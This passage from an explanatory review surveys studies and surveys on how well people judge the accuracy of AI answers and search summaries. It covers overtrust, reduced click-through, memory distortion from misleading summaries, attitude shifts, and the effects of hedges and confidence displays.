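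Readers in all three groups were about equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUCs were about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The true figures may be slightly higher if the researchers used their formula as printed, because it gives no credit for ties.

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions across the range of the model's confidence, which brought in many hard ones. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual performance would have overestimated it by 22 points. The choice of questions can't explain all of the overestimation, though, because readers' calibration error was largest for PaLM2, which did about as well on the chosen questions as on the full set (50% against 51%).

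### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and a version with no reasons. Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty, as they should be if the wording is informative.

Readers' confidence also rose with the length of the explanation. They trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (median 115 words) more than its short ones (median 34 words). Yet the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Most participants didn't know the subjects well, so they had no way to test the additional reasons a longer explanation gave them to agree.

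Participants saw the three wordings regardless of how confident the model was. To estimate the effect of matching wording to confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" for a low-confidence answer. For GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 and their AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694. The gains were smaller for PaLM2, where the error fell to 0.225 and the AUC rose to 0.652. For trivia, the error fell to 0.111 and the AUC rose to 0.689.

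These figures are somewhat too favourable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

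Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. When the wording matched, their confidence was better, but their answers were right no more often. A reader who learns that a model is unsure of A still doesn't know whether the answer is B, C or D. A reader of a summary is better off because they can open the source.

Summaries also differ from these answers in that one summary can contain a dozen claims, some true and some false, while each answer was either right or wrong. The models are also old. Current ones are right much more often, so readers would overestimate them less if readers' confidence had stayed the same, but it may have risen too.

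Matching the wording to the model's confidence would not fully solve the problem for current models either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average, so the matched wording would often sound too sure.

### Advice that was wrong by design

Constantin (July 2026) reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The figures come from five experiments with 3,132 people, described in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

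The researchers wanted the AI to give wrong answers, so they asked about six visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose these because people rarely write about such details online and models tend to make them up. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. After the first experiment, participants saw saved answers from the model. All participants could choose not to answer.

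The table covers the groups that received no payment for accuracy.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | On request, saved | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | On request, saved | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
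| 3 | On request, saved | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Automatically, saved | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The news report combined results from different experiments. The drop in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% is the largest in the five experiments. The confidence figures come from experiment 2, where those answers fell only from 17% to 1%, and the accuracy figures are averages over the last three experiments.

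The advice was deliberately wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how AI normally affects people's answers. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but often got the others right. People using those models might well have done better than people with no AI.

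In experiment 2, people without AI were 30% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right. Those with AI were 76% confident and got 10% right. If the ratings, which ran from 0 to 100, are treated as probabilities, people overestimated their accuracy by about 2 points without AI and 66 points with it. Accuracy was almost two-thirds lower with AI, so the advice also replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given.

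The experiments show that people didn't recognize the tool's errors, but not that trusting its advice was unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot has usually been right has some reason to believe its answer about a turtle, even if that answer is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether "I don't know" answers would fall as far if the advice were usually right.

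Some groups earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In experiment 2, these incentives reduced requests for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raised accuracy among people with AI from 10% to 17%. They still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time.

With those payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. These participants were 74% confident on average, so answering was usually the right choice given what they believed. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to answer. A simpler explanation is that the threshold stayed the same and the advice raised people's confidence above it. The experiments can't show which is right, but if the second is, the main problem is misplaced confidence rather than people being less willing to admit ignorance.

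In experiment 4, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as an AI Overview does, and the results were similar. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident.

### Good and bad medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people without medical training could tell good medical answers from bad ones. They had GPT-3, a very old model, answer 150 questions from a website where doctors reply to patients, and four physicians graded the answers for accuracy. Then 96 people rated a mix of high-accuracy AI answers, low-accuracy AI answers and the website doctors' replies, without knowing which was which.

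| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Completeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

Readers accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers, almost the same share as of the high-accuracy ones. Treating "valid" and "not valid" as two levels of confidence gives an AUC of about 0.54. This is even lower than in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, though a yes-or-no question records less of what readers think.

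However, "low accuracy" was too harsh a label for some of these answers. An answer received it if three of the four physicians said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said it was accurate. These physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When six other physicians compared the AI answers with the doctors' replies without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the readers' apparent overtrust may therefore result from strict grading.

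Readers also found the doctors' replies harder to understand than the low-accuracy AI answers, rating their understanding at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.48. Clear writing may have helped the AI answers more than their content did.

### Trusting accurate answers too little

The physicians who knew which answers AI had written rated them significantly lower than the doctors' replies for accuracy, strength and completeness. The two groups were different people, but a generally stricter group would have rated the doctors' replies lower too. Knowing that AI wrote an answer apparently made these experts more critical of it.

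Shekar and colleagues found a similar effect when they randomly assigned labels to AI answers shown to 100 people without medical training. Participants trusted the high-accuracy answers more when the label named a doctor as the source than when it named AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The label made no significant difference to their trust in the low-accuracy answers. An AI label may therefore reduce trust in accurate answers without protecting readers from inaccurate ones, although the study could have missed a small effect on the latter.

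People can also lose accuracy by overruling a model. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. The models' overall accuracy was around 50%, so participants were fairly good at recognizing which answers were more likely to be wrong, but they usually didn't know enough to improve on them.

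Older research on advice from other people usually finds that people trust it too little. According to a review cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion, when moving halfway would be more accurate. One possible reason for the difference is that few people have their own opinion about a detail like the color of a turtle in a film.

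### What people say in surveys

Many people also say they distrust AI summaries. In Pew Research Center's August 2025 survey, *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 53% of Americans who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, including only 6% who trusted them a lot. Another 46% had little or no trust. But 72% found the summaries at least somewhat useful.

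Six months later, 60% of US adults said they read AI search summaries (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The two surveys suggest that many readers have little trust in what they read. In the first, at most about 82% of adults said they had seen the summaries, so no more than about 43% of all adults had both seen them and had some trust in them. If trust had changed little by the second survey, at least one adult in six was reading summaries with little or no trust in them.

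People may use AI summaries without fully trusting them, because the summaries appear whether or not anyone wants them and can be a useful starting point. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, based on about 2,000 people in each of six countries, found that 50% of those who had recently seen AI search answers trusted them. Many described using them as a first pass and checking elsewhere when the subject was health or politics. One person applied a modest standard, trusting them because they were "usually close to what I'm looking for".

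The level of trust also depends on what the survey asks about. Three surveys in the UK gave very different results:

- Just 6% said they trusted answers from AI chatbots in the Reuters Institute's 2026 *Digital News Report*, according to Press Gazette.
- Just over a third trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, according to Ipsos' *Trusted News*, a study for the BBC.
- In February 2025, 42% found AI search summaries trustworthy and 35% did not, according to YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?*.

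None of these figures measures how confident people are in a particular AI answer. Someone asked about AI in general may think of the companies behind it, errors they have read about or the risks of medical advice. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans had little or no trust in AI companies to do what is best for users. A person can share that opinion and still be 95% sure that an AI Overview gives a museum's correct opening hours, and that confidence may be justified.

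Survey percentages also measure how many people trust AI, not how accurate they expect it to be. Ipsos contrasts its finding that about a third of people trust AI with the finding by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union that 45% of AI news answers had a significant issue. But people who said they trust AI might expect 95% of summaries to be accurate or only 60%, and some who said they don't might expect 80%. Without those estimates, the survey can't show whether the public trusts AI too much or too little.

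### Who misjudges most

People who think they know a subject may be no better at spotting errors in AI answers. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants what share of similar questions they could answer correctly themselves. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half right on a topic had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, and almost the same calibration error (0.289 against 0.292). Neither difference was meaningful, and the results for PaLM2 were similar. The study tested self-rated knowledge, and real specialists might do better. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, however, physicians who knew which answers came from AI seem to have judged them too harshly.

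People who use AI more tend to trust it more. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), a podcast about the survey, its co-author Amy Ross Arguedas says that the public has little trust in news from chatbots, but people who use them for news trust it quite a lot. Use may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them.

Users may trust chatbots more because they have learned which questions chatbots answer well, so their greater trust isn't evidence of worse judgment. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they often or always clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. If people reported their behavior accurately, some of the trust may come from seeing that the sources supported the answers.

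The evidence on age is also mixed. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 72% read AI search summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). Younger adults trusted AI search answers slightly more than older people did in the Reuters Institute's survey, but in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Neither survey tested which age group was better at recognizing wrong answers.

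## Whether readers check, and what they remember and decide

Google's AI Overview wrongly stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Nothing in its wording looked wrong, but a reader could have found the mistake by opening the website that lists him.

### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults who let Pew track their devices in March 2025. On pages with an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked a result in 15% of visits.

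The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. Pew recorded only the first three links in each summary, so it could have missed clicks on later ones. It also repeated the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different summary in March, or none. Neither problem seems large enough to hide frequent clicking. Nearly half of the trusting readers in the Reuters Institute's survey said they often or always clicked through, so people probably overstate how often they check, although that survey also covered other countries.

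Pew's figures don't show that summaries caused people to click less, because the searches that produced summaries were different from those that didn't. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks a question may want only the answer, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website.

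Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with this problem by assigning people at random. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States used a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks. One group saw Google as usual. For another, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space, which most participants didn't notice. (A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode, but many of its members dropped out.)

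For searches that triggered an overview, people clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid it and 0.38 when they could see it:

Reduction in clicks = (0.61 − 0.38) ÷ 0.61 ≈ 38%

Overviews also made searches with no clicks 33% more common. For searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later revised the two figures to 39.8% and 34.5%. They add that links inside overviews received only about 8% of all clicks, and hiding the overviews made no measurable difference to how people rated their searches.

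### What a missing click means

Neither study shows that people who didn't click trusted the summary too much. Even without a summary, the people Pew tracked clicked a result in only 15% of visits. Someone who reads a museum's opening hours in an overview may have the right answer and no reason to click. Someone else may distrust the overview and search again in different words, which also counts as not clicking.

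A click doesn't prove that a reader checked the summary either, because people also open pages to buy things or read more. A reader who does want to check a claim still has to find the right passage. Browsing records don't show whether the summary was correct or whether the reader believed it, so researchers can't measure misplaced trust from those records alone.

The experiment by Agarwal and Sen shows that overviews reduce how often people see an outside page. That leaves people fewer chances to notice an error, even by accident. In the 2026 audit of trending searches, more than half of the overviews had at least one claim that their sources didn't support.

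### Twenty summaries of a car accident

People who saw an event themselves can also check a summary of it against what they remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how well memory holds up against a misleading summary. They first measured how many errors AI summaries of a simple video contain.

The researchers used two nearly identical animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized both clips five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, with no speculation.

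Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), an account of the study. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road. Each summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes, and on average the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details.

| Error | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| Left out the collision | 95% |
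| Included a less important inaccuracy | 90% |
| Included a critical inaccuracy | 65% |
| Added something that was not in the video | 60% |

These percentages are not general error rates, because the 20 summaries came from only four combinations of model and clip, and one of the models was small and older. Asking for 300 words about a 25-second clip also encourages padding, which may explain some of the extra cars and pedestrians in the summaries.

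Padding can't explain why the models left out the collision, though. Perhaps they failed to detect it in the footage. If so, the fault lies in how they process video and is weak evidence about summaries of written documents.

### What people remembered after reading a summary

For the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 questions, each with two possible answers. The most important question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. The researchers had edited AI-written summaries so that some participants read about the correct sign and others about the wrong one. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a planted error, not of errors the models made themselves.

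Of the people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. They still remembered some of the video, since 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct.

SmarterArticles points out that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss. But if about half the participants read a misleading summary, the margin of error is around 8 percentage points, so their answers may have been no worse than guessing. The difference between the two groups is more informative. Suppose a share s of people gave whatever answer the summary gave, and everyone else answered from memory and was right with probability a. Then:

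Accurate summary: s + (1 − s) × a = 0.836

Misleading summary: (1 − s) × a = 0.448

Subtracting the second line from the first gives s = 0.388, so a = 0.448 ÷ 0.612, or about 0.73. In this simple model, about 39% of people followed the text, and the other 61% were right about 73% of the time.

People may have followed the text for different reasons. Some may have remembered the sign until the summary changed their memory. Others may never have noticed the sign, so the summary filled a gap. A few may have remembered it correctly but trusted a written account more than their own memory from a day or two before. A question with two options can't separate these cases, and the summary distorted an existing memory only in the first. A third group whose summary didn't mention the sign would have shown how many people remembered it unaided.

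The effect may have been larger because participants read the summary and took the test in the same session. In a 1978 experiment with the same two signs, which SmarterArticles describes, the psychologists Loftus, Miller and Burns found that misleading information did more damage when people received it just before a test than just after the event. But the timing is realistic, since people often read a recap just before they have to write or talk about what happened.

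Sim and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), this made no difference, and neither did people's familiarity with AI or trust in it. An AI label therefore did not protect readers, but the result also suggests that a person's mistake would have misled them just as much. AI summaries are a particular concern because people read many of them and they contain many errors.

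In another experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, people who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than those who didn't, and the difference could have been due to chance. A chatbot that introduced false details during a conversation had the largest effect. The results may differ because Sim and colleagues planted a specific error and then asked directly about it. Whatever the reason, 39 percentage points is not a reliable estimate of a misleading summary's usual effect on memory.

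### What this means for human review

Organizations that use AI to draft records often rely on a person to correct its mistakes. Sim and colleagues warn that "human memory can instead be distorted by these mistakes". This is a serious problem for a police officer who checks an AI-written report from memory, because reading the report may change that memory.

The warning applies less to reviewers who can replay the recording, because Sim and colleagues tested what people remembered, not how many errors they would find with the video available.

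Actively reviewing an AI-generated report seems to help somewhat. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, gave them an AI-generated police report. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, they write that errors in such a report can distort memory and perceptions of the incident. Actively reviewing the report gave partial protection.

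Reviewers may have a lot to correct. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) covers experimental AI analysis of police body camera footage. Of the events the models reported, 13.6% to 29.5% were not supported by the footage, and the models attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Linking each claim to the relevant moment in the footage makes checking quick, but as the paper points out, the link can also make a wrong claim look already checked, as a citation can in a search summary.

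Officers could avoid part of the memory problem by writing down what they remember before they read the AI's draft. The draft couldn't have influenced that record, and officers could use the footage to settle any differences between the two. None of these studies seems to have tested that order.

### How search summaries change attitudes

A summary can also influence readers through what it includes, even if it states nothing false. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. For each topic, every page had the same mix of 12 results, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

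Some pages also had a summary of about 100 words that GPT-4o had written from those results, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The summary was at the top or in the middle of the page. It added no information to the results, so any effect came from selection and emphasis.

Participants then used 6-point scales to rate their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy. The table shows how far the average rating moved toward the summary's side, compared with the ratings of people who saw no summary.

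| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Policy support | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

Xu, Dash and colleagues conclude that the summaries influenced all three outcomes. The data clearly support this for summaries of harms, but summaries of benefits significantly changed only attitudes. The conclusion is based on a test of both kinds together, which can be significant even if only one kind had an effect. However, the differences between the two kinds were not significant, so the data don't show that summaries of harms are more persuasive.

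The effects on attitudes were modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, but notable because people could see results for both sides on the same page. This comes close to directly testing what happens when a summary hides a disagreement between its sources. The comparison was with no summary, though, so it can't show how much a balanced summary would have helped.

Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes, but the increase was significant only for summaries of harms (0.26 points, compared with 0.15 for summaries of benefits). Placement did not significantly affect intentions or policy support.

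People who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade in some respects. For summaries of benefits, the effect on attitudes was about 0.25 points larger for each additional point of trust on a 6-point scale. For summaries of harms, the effect on attitudes did not vary significantly with trust, but the effects on intentions and policy support were larger among people who trusted AI more. Xu, Dash and colleagues measured trust after people had seen the page, so finding a summary convincing may have raised people's trust in AI, rather than trust making the summary more convincing. Summaries of benefits also had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic.

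The participants couldn't click on any of the results, so the experiment can't show whether checking the sources would have weakened the effect. They also weren't searching for something they wanted to know. A person deciding whether to give raw milk to a child might read the page much more carefully.

### Summaries that change the tone of a review

The summaries in that experiment were one-sided because the researchers requested it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), models that were not asked to slant their summaries still changed the sentiment of the text, for example from negative to positive, in 26.42% of cases.

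In a study described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products, including headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original review.

Alessa and colleagues describe this as making people "32% more likely" to buy. The difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 60%:

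84 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.6

But the researchers deliberately chose summaries that had drastically changed the review's tone, so the result doesn't show the effect of a typical summary. Even if all of the 26.42% of summaries that changed the tone made people 32 points more likely to buy, and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be only about 8 points (0.264 × 32). The true average is probably lower, since many changes would be less drastic and some would make a review sound worse.

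The models were also small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, so the 26.42% figure may not apply to current models. The researchers tried 18 ways of reducing the models' biases and errors, and none worked in every case.

Live Science's article on the study, *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, wrongly states that AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products. That figure comes from a separate test with questions about news events after the models' training. A reader who checked the paper's abstract would find no such result about products.

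### Influence that readers do not notice

A summary can have more influence on readers' attitudes without gaining more of their trust. In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, a summary at the top of the page changed people's attitudes more than one in the middle, although people trusted it no more.

People's accounts of their own decisions can also be misleading. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of user reviews, participants ranked the summaries below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. Some were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful.

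These participants were already skeptical, so telling them to trust AI less might not have changed much. The paper suggests prompting people to consider how a summary has affected their decision, but leaves testing this to future research.

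## What brings readers' confidence closer to accuracy

A remedy can reduce the number of wrong answers readers accept without making them better at spotting errors, because they may accept fewer answers overall, right or wrong. Suppose a reader sees 100 AI answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. The table shows what the reader accepts without help and with each of two remedies that reduce overreliance by the same amount.

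| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 54 of 60 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 62 | 0.55 |
| General doubt | 42 of 60 (70%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 58 | 0.55 |
| Better discrimination | 54 of 60 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 70 | 0.65 |

A correct judgment here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. When readers can only accept or reject, the AUC depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates:

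AUC = 0.5 + (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ 2

General doubt leaves the AUC unchanged and makes the reader get four fewer judgments right. It may still be worthwhile for something like a drug dose, where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Small differences in wording can change how often people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% on "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". Reliance differed by 32 points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which mean nearly the same thing. Chance may explain part of that difference. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.

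A 2023 experiment tested whether hedging reduces overreliance. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) later adapted its measures in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. In the 2023 experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but". Everyone could also search the web.

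People who saw AI answers without hedges answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%, but the rise to 67.9% with impersonal hedges was not significant. The group without AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

The next table separates the answers with hedges from those without.

| Wording | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | AUC |
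|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 0.68 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 0.71 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.66 |

First-person and impersonal hedges both reduced overreliance, but people hardly got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The impersonal hedge mostly made people more doubtful in general, as they also rejected many more right answers. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones probably came from extra checking. People in the first-person group reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

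Hedges can help readers more when they match the model's actual confidence. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, such hedges raised readers' AUC for GPT-3.5, a measure of how well their confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, by about 0.1.

### What "very likely" means

Even a well-placed hedge fails if readers take it to mean a different probability from the one it signals in the model's answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases from older psychology studies, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted GPT-4o to use such phrases when answering science questions, and calculated which score for each phrase best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers were right.

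| Phrase | People's average probability | GPT-4o's fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

GPT-4o's scores reflect how often its answers were right, not how it interprets words like "very likely". Every score in the paper's comparison is a multiple of 1/31, which suggests that the scores were stretched to fill the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.355 therefore probably doesn't mean that 35.5% of the "very likely" answers were right.

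People take "very likely" as much stronger than "I think", but GPT-4o was more often right when it said "I think". On a set of school math problems, scoring GPT-4o's phrases by how people interpret them gave an AUC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Using the fitted scores instead raised it to about 0.6.

A reader would therefore have to learn how often each model is right when it uses a given phrase to express confidence, and perhaps relearn this for each subject. That is too much to expect of someone who uses several chatbots. Software could instead turn a model's phrase into a percentage or a more suitable phrase.

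### Putting a risk into words

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites evidence that people with weak number skills often misread percentages. Words are easier to grasp, but people interpret them differently, and even experts can choose them badly. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category reflects how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how much it raises the risk, and the public alarm that followed came largely from confusing the two.

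Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether nine models could turn numerical risks into words. Each model received 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction to a drug. It chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The closer together the estimates were, the more certain the prediction. Models scored up to 1 for using stronger phrases with higher numbers, and lost points for leaving some phrases unused.

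GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. A different measure of spread raised GPT-5.4's certainty score to 0.57, but models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, which suggests that their difficulty was in choosing the words.

All nine models also tended to overstate likelihood compared with expert scales, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one percentage point on average. The study had no human readers, so it can't show how people would understand the phrases. A summary could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by keeping the source's figure beside the phrase, as in "unlikely (about 15%)".

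### Confidence labels

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Half the answers were wrong. Some screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%), regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

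On a five-point scale, answers with a high-confidence sign averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence sign 3.62. Right and wrong answers had about the same averages (3.77 and 3.62), even though one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. The effect of the signs did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a misleading sign can do about as much harm as an accurate one does good. If the two effects add up, signs that were always accurate would double the difference between right and wrong answers to about 0.3 points, which is still small.

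The effect may be larger in ordinary use, since these participants judged a single static image and had no decision to make. But in interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a confidence score as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

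### Marking the answer, each step or each word

A single score can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore tested finer displays with 192 people, who had to have a degree but no medical occupation. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four. There were four groups of 48:

- The first saw the answer alone.
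- The second also saw a bar giving the model's uncertainty about the whole answer.
- The third saw a diagram of the main claim, with the arguments for and against it and an uncertainty score for each.
- The fourth saw words shaded in red, darker where the model had been less sure of its choice of word.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI overall | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers correct |
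|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays reduced overreliance or helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Marking individual words increased trust in both right and wrong answers, raising agreement with each by about six points. The other displays did not significantly change agreement, and none of the differences in accuracy was significant.

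Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level shading reassured people. The measure behind the shading may be part of the problem, because a model can give similar probabilities to "large" and "big" when the fact is not in doubt, and it can give a high probability to a false date. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

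With the step-by-step diagram, people checked outside sources less often. They opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without an uncertainty display, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They agreed with the AI about as often either way, so the diagram seems to have replaced outside checking. It also lowered their confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5, which may be an improvement, since people without a display were quite confident but wrong about a third of the time.

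People in this study opened links far more often than the Google users that Pew tracked, probably because the task put the links and a search panel beside the question. Many still failed to correct the AI's errors. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident but got only half the answers right. Encouraging people to check is of limited use when they can't understand what they find.

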